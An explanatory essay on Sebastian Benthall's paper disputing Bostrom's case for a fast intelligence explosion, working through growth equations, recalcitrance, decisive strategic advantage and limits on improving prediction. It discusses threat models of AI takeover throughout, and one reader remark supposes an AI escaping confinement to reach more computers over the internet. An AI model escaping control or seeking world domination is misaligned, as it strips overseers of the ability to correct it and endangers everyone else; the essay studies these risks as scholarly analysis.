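# Sebastian Benthall's "Don't Fear the Reaper" and Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion

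## Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff, and how Benthall came to answer it

Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper: Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument* (2015) is a short paper on whether an artificial intelligence could quickly make itself vastly more intelligent. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that such a rise is likely and could decide the future of humanity. Benthall, of the School of Information at UC Berkeley, replies that improvement may get harder as a system gets smarter, and that an AI can do little to improve its predictions by rewriting its own algorithms. If so, a sudden rise is very unlikely. Despite the subtitle, Benthall writes near the end that the arguments are not decisive. They are still worth testing because they focus on how fast improvement gets harder, which Bostrom's forecast depends on and neither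 author measured.

### Takeoff speeds and the crossover

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chapter 4 of the book (pp. 62–77) covers the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he calls the takeoff. It begins when a machine matches one representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, as of 2014. It ends when the machine far surpasses the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. How long the takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins, so one can believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect a short takeoff.

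Bostrom distinguishes a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, from a moderate one, which lasts months or years, and a slow one, which lasts decades or centuries. In a slow takeoff, governments could train experts, negotiate treaties and try one policy after another. A moderate takeoff would leave time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, people would have only the preparations they had already made.

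The speed of a takeoff also affects how far ahead the leading project would finish. Bostrom looks at six twentieth-century military and space technologies, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and finds that the second country trailed the first by one to sixty months. Such leads are longer than a fast takeoff, so the first project to start a takeoff would probably finish before any other began one. Even a moderate takeoff could have a similar result. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where its AI does most of the work of improvement, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its nearest rival reached the nine-month mark. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage.

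In this example, the AI reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover at nine months. After that point, a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the work of others. The AI is then in strong recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement. Bostrom expects an intelligence explosion to follow, in which the AI's intelligence rises at a rapidly accelerating rate.

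### The equation

On page 65 Bostrom puts the problem in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom says the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, effort and recalcitrance.

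Bostrom's forecast comes from the claims he adds to the equation about how effort and recalcitrance will change once machines are about as capable as people. The equation alone predicts nothing, because recalcitrance can be calculated by dividing effort by the resulting progress, so any course of events would fit it.

Bostrom treats recalcitrance as variable. He writes on page 66 that the easiest improvements often come first and that returns then diminish as "low-hanging fruits are depleted". But one improvement can also make the next one easier. He gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain to try. For several ways of raising intelligence without machines, recalcitrance increases as gains are made. Better nutrition, for instance, brought large gains where people were badly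 undernourished but brings almost none where they already eat well.

### Why Bostrom expects low resistance near human level

Bostrom calls it "a very unsafe assumption" that going from human to superhuman ability must be harder than reaching human ability. He gives three main reasons why recalcitrance might instead be low at that point.

One possibility is that a single missing insight could hold AI back. If programmers found that insight after everything else was in place, their system might jump from below human level to far above it. Progress could also go unseen. Bostrom imagines an AI with a set of specialized problem-solving techniques and a weaker faculty of general reasoning. As long as the general faculty gives worse answers than the specialized techniques, improving it doesn't raise the system's performance. Once it gives better answers, performance starts to climb as fast as the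 general faculty improves, with no increase in effort.

An AI could also make quick gains by reading. Bostrom describes one that knows little when it reaches roughly adult ability, but reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old at the speed of a computer. Within weeks it could absorb the Library of Congress and know more than any human being, without any improvement in its algorithms.

The remaining reason is hardware. A project whose AI had just reached human level could buy more computers to run more copies of it, or to run it faster. For a program that fits on a personal computer, Bostrom estimates that a million dollars would multiply the available hardware by thousands. Custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred.

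The arguments from text and hardware both require the AI to reach human level without having already used the resource, a condition Bostrom states for text on page 71. A commenter in a 2014 online discussion of the chapter asked why anyone should expect that. Developers who had a machine that could read quickly would surely have given it the internet long before it matched an adult, and developers who could gain from more hardware would have bought it. Bostrom concedes part of this on page 77, where he allows that the first human-level AI may come from a large project already running on expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. The argument from a missing insight does not depend on unused resources, but it is the hardest of the three to assess in advance. It is also not specific to intelligence, since someone could say of almost any stalled technology that it is one idea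 away from working.

### Why Bostrom expects effort to rise

Low recalcitrance is only half of the case, and Bostrom says a fast takeoff does not require it. One could occur with recalcitrance constant "or even moderately increasing", provided optimization power grows quickly enough (p. 73). He expects that power to grow in two phases.

Before the crossover, the growth comes from people, because a machine that reaches human level will attract money, researchers and computing power to its own project and to the wider field. After the crossover, the growth comes from the machine, because any gain in the AI's capability also adds to the effort going into its next improvement. If recalcitrance is constant, this feedback makes intelligence grow exponentially, and Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be a matter of seconds in some scenarios.

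Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, tested both phases against examples. For the first, Grace compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress in the technology, and saw "surprisingly little relationship" between them. This suggests that investment can rise quickly without a similar rise in progress, though it is only one case, examined briefly, and funding is not the same as quality-weighted effort.

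Google is the example for the second phase. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend half a percent of their working time searching. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 0.05% sooner. This feedback is far too weak to matter. To reach crossover, a project must supply most of what it needs for its own progress, and Bostrom does not say how close to human level an AI would be when it did this.

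Bostrom concludes that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" than a slow one, though he does not rule out a slow takeoff. He adds that nobody yet knows much about how recalcitrance behaves in the range that matters, and that it is especially unclear how hard it would be to improve a human-level AI's software.

### The premise under attack

Grace also set out the chapter's reasoning as ten steps, which in slightly different words run as follows:

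1. Growth in intelligence is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. When AI reaches human level, the recalcitrance of AI research will probably fall or hold steady.
3. The optimization power spent on AI research will increase after that.
4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay similarly high for some time before crossover.
5. Either a high ratio before crossover produces explosive growth, or crossover is close.
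6. A human-level AI will therefore reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own capacity.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. An AI at crossover will therefore reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. A human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

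Grace gives page references for steps 2, 3 and 7 but none for steps 4, 5 and 8, which are assumptions the argument appears to need. Grace did not think the argument held, and considered step 5 the most controversial. Grace also reports an objection from the economist Robin Hanson that bears on that step, which is that a single project is unlikely to quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

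Benthall disputes step 8. Bostrom comes closest to stating it on page 76, where he says that recalcitrance might decline around human level and then stay low for some distance past the crossover, perhaps until the system approaches physical limits. He presents this as a possibility and refers back to his earlier reasons. An AI can improve faster for a while by reading a new library or using more of the available computers, but each of these gains runs out. For recalcitrance to stay low through the long stretch from crossover to superintelligence, new sources of easy improvement must keep appearing, and there is little to support that except the hope that better AI research will keep finding them.

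Benthall reached this weak point through a separate reconstruction of the argument in numbered propositions. The fourth is that a system working on its own intelligence will improve at an accelerating rate if recalcitrance is low enough. Benthall's summary gives only one reason for low recalcitrance, the physical nature of computers, and omits the unread text and the missing insight. Benthall also wrongly states that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance *increasing* in intelligence", and then suggests that it might increase as the low-hanging fruit is picked. Bostrom had used the same image for the same purpose on page 66.

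A narrower version of the complaint is correct. In a box on pages 75 to 77, Bostrom solves his equation for constant and falling recalcitrance, but not for rising recalcitrance. He asserts that explosive growth would follow "under a fairly wide range" of recalcitrance curves, but doesn't show where that range ends. Bostrom and Benthall agree that improvement can get harder, but disagree about whether it gets harder fast enough to cancel the growth in effort.

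### How the paper came about

Benthall's first response to Bostrom did not address the speed of takeoff. In 2014, after hearing Bostrom speak at Berkeley, Benthall wrote *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* for LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He begins by supposing that a machine is already all-powerful at optimizing something, and asks what it should optimize if human history is to continue.

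The proposed answer used logical depth, the computer scientist Charles Bennett's measure of complexity. Roughly, an object's depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from a fully compressed description. A long row of ones is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly, and a random string is shallow because its shortest description is little more than the string itself. The answers to a long list of hard logical puzzles are deep because a computer has to work them out. If u is the state of the universe and h is a record of humanity up to now, Benthall's machine would maximize D(u/h) / D(u), where D(u) is the depth of u and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has h. The aim was to favour computation that builds on what humanity has done and penalize computation that ignores it.

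Readers doubted that the formula would protect anyone. One reader imagined people enslaved as the moving parts of a giant computer, an arrangement that might score well under the formula. During the exchange Benthall decided that the formula was wrong and replaced it with (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u), and he later wrote a separate post about the revised idea. This whole discussion assumed that the machine was powerful. In the paper, Benthall examined that assumption by asking whether a machine could become so powerful by improving itself.

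The paper has a 2015 copyright line in the format of the AI conference AAAI. Benthall posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 27 February 2017, apparently with little further editing, since the word "cite" still appears in brackets in two places where a reference should be. It lists three references, two of them by Bostrom. Benthall announced the preprint on LessWrong in a post also titled *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), where he described the argument as more than a year old and possibly dated, and asked readers where the debate had moved since Bostrom's book. He wrote that his practical aim was to shift attention from AI theory towards how society organizes the collection and retention of data.

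Benthall's scepticism about AI risk is unusual. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey hostile to most of the positions it covers, report that sceptics frequently say superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years away and conclude that work on the danger can wait. Benthall makes no claim about dates, and he accepts for the sake of argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that exponential growth in intelligence would be enough to produce one.

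The replies on LessWrong were mostly critical. One reader called the title hyperbole, since the argument was admittedly not decisive, and added that Benthall's interest in regulating computing hardware and data storage was hard to reconcile with a claim to have refuted Bostrom. Another reader thought the conclusion might be roughly right, but that the argument kept switching between the claim that self-improvement must eventually reach a limit and the claim that it will already be difficult at human level. This reader supposed that Bostrom believed there were more easy improvements left to make than Benthall did.

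## When rising recalcitrance prevents an explosion

To find where Bostrom's case might fail, Benthall breaks it into eight numbered propositions. In shortened form they are:

1. A system that is intelligent enough compared with its rivals will gain a decisive strategic advantage and determine the fate of the world.
2. A system that undergoes an intelligence explosion is likely to gain that advantage.
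3. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
4. When a system works on its own intelligence, optimization power rises with intelligence, so growth accelerates rapidly if recalcitrance is low enough.
5. Any intelligent system will have, or will develop, the aim of becoming more intelligent, because intelligence helps with other goals.
6. A machine's goals are unlikely to match human values.
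7. Recalcitrance is probably lower for machines than for people, because of the physical properties of computers.
8. A system whose intelligence grows exponentially is undergoing an intelligence explosion that will lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

Benthall provisionally accepts Propositions 1 and 8, leaves 6 and 7 to future work, and proposes to examine 2 to 5, but focuses almost entirely on Proposition 4 and its condition that recalcitrance be "sufficiently low". Benthall's main remark about the aim of self-improvement in Proposition 5 is that wanting to become more intelligent is not enough without the ability to do it.

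Proposition 7, the claim that machines are easier to improve than people, can be set aside here because Benthall's objection concerns how recalcitrance changes, not how high it is. A machine could be easier to improve than a brain at every stage and still get harder to improve with each step.

### Two growth models

Benthall first writes optimization power as aI + b, where I is the system's intelligence, aI is the system's own contribution, and b is the contribution of outsiders such as a research team. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

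dI/dt = (aI + b) / k

This gives exponential growth, however large k is. Multiplying k by a thousand only makes each doubling take a thousand times as long. The words "sufficiently low" in Proposition 4 are misleading, since the level of recalcitrance sets only the pace of exponential growth, and recalcitrance has to rise for that growth to end.

In the second model recalcitrance rises in a straight line with intelligence, as cI + d:

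dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I becomes large, b and d matter less and the speed approaches a/c, so the system's growth becomes linear. Benthall concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion and much less risk of catastrophe. He thinks recalcitrance might rise because searching for improvements takes more work once the easy ones are gone.

In this example, the system starts at I = 1, with a = b = 1. The table shows how long it takes to reach higher levels when recalcitrance is constant and when it rises in two different ways. Recalcitrance starts at 1 in each case, so all three begin at the same speed.

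| Level reached | R = 1 | R = 0.1I + 0.9 | R = 0.001I + 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 13 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 105 | 7.2 |

With R = 0.1I + 0.9, the system takes only a third longer to reach level 10 than it would under constant recalcitrance, but about seventeen times as long to reach level 1,000. If a system at level 10 could already overpower everyone else, Benthall's slowdown would come too late. With R = 0.001I + 0.999, growth also becomes linear eventually, but up to level 1,000 it is hard to distinguish from an explosion. A commenter on Benthall's LessWrong post, who agreed that recalcitrance can't be constant, compared mould in a fridge with a nuclear explosion, since both grow exponentially at first and then level off, but at very different scales.

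The speed of the takeoff also depends on the length of a time unit. If a unit is a day, the slower rise to 1,000 takes three and a half months, a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, but if it is a year, the same rise takes more than a century.

### The cases Bostrom worked out

Bostrom mentions rising recalcitrance but never calculates its effect. In his chapter's mathematical box, he starts with constant recalcitrance, which he calls "a rather special case", and then moves to a more explosive one.

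In that second case, a steady effort from outside doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. Steady effort produces exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's power. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance keeps falling this way after the AI begins to contribute. After the crossover, capacity doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. At 18 months the equation gives an infinite value, but Bostrom adds that physical limits would break the pattern before then.

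He based the 18-month figure roughly on Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power per dollar, combined with advances in software. But he concedes in an endnote that the chip industry's investment and staff grew as it achieved those doublings, and that Moore's law looks slower after allowing for this. According to a summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds the assumption of rapidly falling recalcitrance implausible because fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence.

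The infinite value itself is also a problem. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that equations like Bostrom's treat improvement as continuous, whereas an AI must finish one round of work before the next can benefit from it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into 18 months, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, by Ord's estimate, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Neither Bostrom's box nor Benthall's reply accounts for this delay, which would slow an AI's progress even if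 recalcitrance never rose.

### How fast recalcitrance has to rise

Benthall states that in the second model the speed approaches a/c from below, but this holds only if ad is greater than bc. That condition means the system's own efforts raise optimization power faster than recalcitrance rises, relative to their starting values. In the example with R = 0.1I + 0.9, ad is 0.9 and bc is 0.1, so the speed climbs from 2 towards 10. If outsiders contributed ten times as much (b = 10), the speed would start at 11 and fall towards 10. The error doesn't weaken Benthall's argument, since growth becomes linear either way. When people supply most of the optimization power, his model even allows progress to slow from the start.

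A straight line is only one way for recalcitrance to rise. For a more general version, leave out the outside help, let optimization power equal I, and let recalcitrance equal I^p. Then

dI/dt = I / I^p = I^(1−p)

Each doubling of intelligence takes 2^p times as long as the one before. When p is 0.1, that is 7% longer, and when p is 1, it is twice as long. Starting again from I = 1, the times are:

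| p | Kind of growth | To reach 10 | To reach 100 | To reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | infinite at time 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0 | exponential | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | accelerating, but slower than exponential | 2.6 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| 1 | linear | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 2 | slowing down | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Any p above 0 ends exponential growth, so Benthall's argument needs only a small p to hold in a narrow sense. But growth keeps accelerating as long as p is below 1. At p = 0.1, a thousandfold rise takes 10 time units, compared with 6.9 under exponential growth, and that delay is too small to reassure anyone worried about an explosion.

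A LessWrong commenter called dogiv raised a related objection, replying to Benthall that the argument needs recalcitrance to increase "at least linearly with intelligence in the range of interest" and that the paper gives little support for this. In the general model, a linear rise is exactly enough to stop acceleration when effort is proportional to intelligence. But this condition is somewhat too strict for avoiding an explosion. At p = 0.5 growth still accelerates, but a thousandfold rise takes almost nine times as long as under exponential growth, which could turn a takeoff of weeks into one of more than a year. Still, dogiv is right about the lack of support. Search costs are a reason to expect p to be above 0, but we can't infer from them whether it is 0.1 or 1.

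The value of p can also change. Recalcitrance could rise steeply for a while and then fall when a new method opens up. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range are evidence about an explosion, but can neither confirm it nor rule it out unless one already knows the form of the equation. So dogiv's phrase "range of interest" is important, because the relevant range for recalcitrance is from human level to the level at which a system becomes dangerous.

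Some replies to the argument from diminishing returns show only that rising recalcitrance need not impose a ceiling on improvement, not that an explosion could still happen. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, notes that a sum can grow without limit even though each term is smaller than the last, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. But that sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. An AI that improved on such a schedule would pose no threat of a sudden takeoff, even though its improvement would have no upper limit.

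### When effort grows faster than intelligence

Both of Benthall's models make optimization power a linear function of intelligence, but Bostrom's argument allows it to grow faster. Suppose that each time a system's intelligence doubles, its owners also run twice as many copies, because the system has become cheaper to run or has earned the money for more computers. Optimization power then quadruples. If recalcitrance only doubles, the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance doubles along with intelligence, and growth is exponential again.

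Economists have a standard model of this kind. Ord starts from Charles Jones's 1995 equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because exponential population growth kept adding researchers as ideas got harder to find.

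For an AI that does its own research, Ord lets A stand for how efficiently the AI uses computing power. The amount of AI labour is then the stock of computing power C multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ equals β, growth is exponential even though ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of computers stays fixed. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, and slower if it is smaller. So the same rise in difficulty can permit an explosion or prevent one, depending on how much useful work the extra labour adds. Ord cautions that this models only an explosion in efficiency. An AI that became cheaper to run would not necessarily become able to do anything new.

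Outside investment can have a similar effect. If recalcitrance is proportional to intelligence and outside effort grows exponentially, intelligence also grows exponentially, at half the rate. This lasts only while investors keep increasing their spending exponentially, which they cannot do indefinitely if the economy grows more slowly. One participant in the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book wanted a quantitative sense of how far optimization power would grow. Without one, we cannot judge whether effort would grow fast enough to offset a given rise in recalcitrance.

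### The missing unit

Benthall acknowledges that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, but still considers the model useful for making intuitions explicit. The lack of units is a more serious problem than he suggests, because whether growth counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

Another participant in the reading group asked how to compare two computers of different power. The faster one might compute twice as many square roots in the same time, which suggests that it is twice as intelligent. Or it might predict the weather a fixed number of days further ahead, which suggests that it is more intelligent by a fixed amount. Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess. Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithms of a more basic measure based on the odds of winning. If a program gains the same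 number of points every year, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

The same change of scale undoes Benthall's distinction. In the example with R = 0.1I + 0.9, intelligence ends up rising by 10 in each unit of time. If the same system's intelligence is measured as J = 2^(I/10), it ends up doubling in each unit of time, which is an intelligence explosion under Proposition 8. Bostrom's case has the same weakness, because the constant recalcitrance that yields exponential growth on one scale is not constant on another.

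Changing the scale used to measure intelligence does not change how long a system takes to reach a particular ability, such as doing a year of a research team's work in a day. A forecast of that time would therefore mean the same thing to Benthall and Bostrom. Alternatively, one could define a system's intelligence as the amount of useful improvement work it does per day. The system's optimization power would then be proportional to its intelligence by definition, and researchers could try to measure p. But this definition would not measure the system's skill at strategy or persuasion, which also matter for Bostrom's fears.

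### Steady growth can be dangerous too

Proposition 8 makes exponential growth a sufficient condition for a decisive strategic advantage but not a necessary one, so Benthall cannot infer from the absence of such growth that the danger has mostly gone. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and never accelerates it further. The shape of the growth curve would not change, but each year would bring a decade of progress, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

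A steady pace could also let one project dominate the others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) imagined AI progress as a repeat of the Industrial Revolution, ten to a hundred times faster and spread across many projects. Kokotajlo argued that a country thirty years ahead of all others during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered them. At the faster pace, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

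Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had mistakenly confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries that its rivals can also use, faster progress shortens the time they need to catch up. He still thought a company would probably have enough of a lead if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

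Benthall expected slower growth to produce many competing systems instead of a single dominant one, and his model gives that some support. Suppose one of two identical projects starts five time units before the other. When the follower reaches an intelligence of 1,000, the leader is about 150 times as intelligent under constant recalcitrance, but only 5% ahead with R = 0.1I + 0.9. Even in the second case, though, the leader is already at about 29 when the follower starts at 1. If that lead is enough to disable a rival, the follower will never catch up.

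## Whether an AI can improve its own predictions

The growth models don't establish how steeply recalcitrance rises. In his second argument, Benthall tries to determine this for one ability, prediction, which can be defined exactly in statistical terms. He chose prediction because it helps with almost any goal. Several of the dangerous skills on Bostrom's list, such as hacking and social manipulation, depend partly on predicting how a network or a person will react.

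Benthall adds a ninth proposition to the eight he drew from Bostrom: becoming more intelligent in a domain includes getting better at predicting what happens in it. Self-improvement is one domain where this applies, because an AI would have to predict which changes to its own design would help. Benthall infers that if prediction is very hard to improve, no AI could set off an intelligence explosion by itself.

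Few of his critics dispute the proposition, but an AI might need less foresight than it implies. The AI could try thousands of changes to its code and keep those that score well on a test. Evolution produced the human brain in a similar way, without foresight. Better predictions would reduce the number of wasted trials.

### Bayes' rule and the four factors

Benthall models the AI as an agent that follows Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some data D have come in:

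P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. P(D) is the probability of the data over all the hypotheses, which the agent gets by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding up the results. Dividing by P(D) makes the final probabilities, called posteriors and written P(H|D), sum to one.

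On this model an agent can improve its predictions in four ways, and Benthall asks how strongly each resists the agent's own efforts.

| Factor | What limits it | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a perfect update | infinite at the limit |
| Speed | the hardware | infinite at the limit |
| Prior | the true prior | infinite; the agent cannot alter it |
| Data | nothing | unknown |

Accuracy means how closely the agent's calculation matches the formula. Many real programs only approximate the formula, so they can improve until the calculation is exact. Faster algorithms also help, up to the limits of the hardware. A better prior gives more probability to whatever process produces the data. But Benthall defines the prior as the part of the agent's expectations that does not come from data, so the agent could improve it only by luck.

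The agent's remaining option is to collect more data, which requires interacting with the thing it wants to predict. How hard this is depends on the environment. Benthall adds that more data can make predictions worse if the sample is biased.

Benthall concludes from this that the recalcitrance of prediction is "prohibitively high" for an explosion driven by changes to algorithms. To improve its predictions, an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data. If those became harder to find as the AI grew more capable, recalcitrance would rise with intelligence, and the chance of an explosion could be negligible. The paper gives no evidence that they would become harder to find.

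### Limits that may be far away

The top comment on Benthall's LessWrong post objected to the phrase "prohibitively high" because the table shows only that improvement has a limit, not that it gets much harder near human level.

A made-up formula shows how large the gap between these claims can be. Let x be a system's accuracy as a share of the greatest possible accuracy, and let recalcitrance be 1/(1 − x), which becomes infinite as x approaches 1. Recalcitrance is 1.01 at 1% of the limit and 2 at 50%, so accuracy can rise fiftyfold while recalcitrance roughly doubles. For a system that starts at 90%, increasing accuracy by a tenth, to 99%, raises recalcitrance from 10 to 100. Both cases are consistent with Benthall's entry "infinite at the limit".

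Another commenter gave a reason to think the limit is distant. A human brain uses about as much power as a light bulb and has to fit through the birth canal, yet a brain with those limits made John von Neumann an exceptional mathematician. Machines have neither restriction. This is some evidence about how far improvement could go, but not about how long it would take. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a sceptical essay on Bostrom's book, similarly argues that even if all human minds occupy a narrow band of possible intelligence, as Bostrom argues, an AI might still take a long time to cross it.

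Benthall's conclusion applies only to an AI that rewrites its algorithms without acquiring new hardware or data, whereas Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because an AI could buy more computers and read more text. One reader thought everyone already assumed that a dangerous AI would have to get resources from outside. Another pointed out that modest self-improvement might be enough for an AI to escape confinement and reach more computers over the internet.

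### How an agent can learn a prior

The entry for the prior makes the strongest claim in the table, and a coin example shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 90% of the time, and in fact it is weighted. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "weighted" by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Ten typical flips, with nine heads and one tail, multiply the odds by about 40.

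To be 95% confident that a coin is weighted, an agent needs odds of 19 to 1. If its prior is 50%, it starts at even odds and reaches 19 to 1 after about 8 typical flips. If its prior is 1%, it starts at 99 to 1 against, so the flips must multiply the odds by 1,881, which takes about 20 flips, or about 12 more than with the better prior.

The agent can get that prior from experience rather than luck. If it has already tested a hundred coins from the same mint and found half of them weighted, 50% is a sensible prior for the next one. Benthall could reply that this counts as learning from data, and by his definition it does. But then his "infinite" recalcitrance applies only to the expectations the agent had before it observed anything. An AI that had learned from a large body of text would start almost every new problem with a prior learned elsewhere.

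The model also takes the list of hypotheses as given. An agent that has never considered a weighted coin in effect gives that hypothesis a prior of zero, and no number of flips can raise it. Someone has to think of the hypothesis first, as scientists do when they propose a new theory. An AI could get better at thinking of new hypotheses, but none of the four factors clearly covers this ability.

### The cost of exact reasoning

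The LessWrong commenter dogiv argued that reasoning is more than repeated use of Bayes' rule, because otherwise people would differ in intelligence only through their processing speed and their data. In dogiv's view, the main skill is approximating the likelihood well when data and memory are scarce, which takes simple but accurate models of the world.

The size of the exact calculation supports this. Suppose an agent describes a situation with 100 yes-or-no facts and treats every combination as a separate hypothesis. There are about 10^30 combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Any real system is therefore very far from a perfect update on such a problem, and a better approximation could improve it greatly.

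Speed also depends on the algorithm. If the 100 facts are independent, the agent can handle each one separately and get the same exact answer in a few hundred steps, which removes nearly all the work without a faster computer. Most real problems don't simplify so neatly, and programmers may find the easiest shortcuts first. Benthall could therefore still be right that recalcitrance will rise, but this does not follow from the existence of a perfect update.

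### How much room there is above human prediction

In a 2016 critique of Bostrom's book, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a similar argument, based on the world instead of the agent. He argued that uncertainty builds up as a forecast reaches further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, for example, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Benthall's table lists no upper bound for data, but in a system like this even excellent data soon stop being useful.

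Lawrence's limit is harder to escape than Benthall's, because a machine cannot remove it by improving its own code or hardware. The limit still leaves open how far intelligence could rise before levelling off. Lawrence tended to agree with Bostrom that this would happen far above the present human level, though he doubted the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests.

Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* responds directly to Lawrence. Sotala also treats intelligence as a matter of prediction and accepts that prediction has limits, but sees no reason to assume that humans are close to them.

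Much of the evidence comes from people who predict unusually well. Sotala's 2016 draft describes the Good Judgment Project, a contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which participants forecast events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a given date. The best participants, called superforecasters, had no special expertise on most of the questions, yet they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

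This is a problem for Benthall's argument, because the superforecasters had worse data than the analysts and the same kind of brain. Much of their advantage came from their method. One of them, when asked whether tests would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, and then listed the ways it could have got there. People can usually keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how events will unfold. Sotala expects that an AI with more working memory could keep track of many more, and correct its model when a forecast failed.

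The same draft reports evidence that supports Lawrence. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The superforecasters' questions mostly concerned the next few months or a year, so their success shows that forecasts over that span can be improved, but not whether forecasts over decades can be.

Sotala became more cautious about how quickly AI systems could become dominant. The draft's abstract said this could plausibly happen within days or weeks. The revised abstract omits that claim, though the paper still says a fairly rapid rise "cannot be ruled out".

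### Unread data and data an AI makes for itself

Benthall leaves the recalcitrance of data unknown, and dogiv suggested that it might at first be very low. An AI with internet access could process only a small part of what was there, so it would have plenty to learn before it needed to collect new data. This argument resembles Bostrom's example of the unread library and has the same weakness, since developers already train language models on enormous amounts of public text. Reading also can't supply facts that nobody has recorded, such as the results of experiments not yet run. Still, dogiv agreed with Benthall that strict limits on access to data would probably slow an explosion.

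In some domains an AI can produce useful data without observing the outside world. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned by playing against itself. Within 24 hours of training it was beating the strongest existing programs. The rules determined the result of each game, so the program got reliable feedback without a human opponent or teacher. But it needed thousands of specialized chips, which fits Benthall's emphasis on hardware.

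Mathematics allows something similar. In a 2016 draft, Sotala noted that theorem-proving programs could identify valid steps but not which ones were worth taking, and suggested that machine learning could supply the missing intuition. DeepMind's AlphaProof did this in 2024. It attempted millions of problems, checked its proofs with the proof checker Lean, and learned from those that passed. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Later systems have used the same kind of checker on open research problems.

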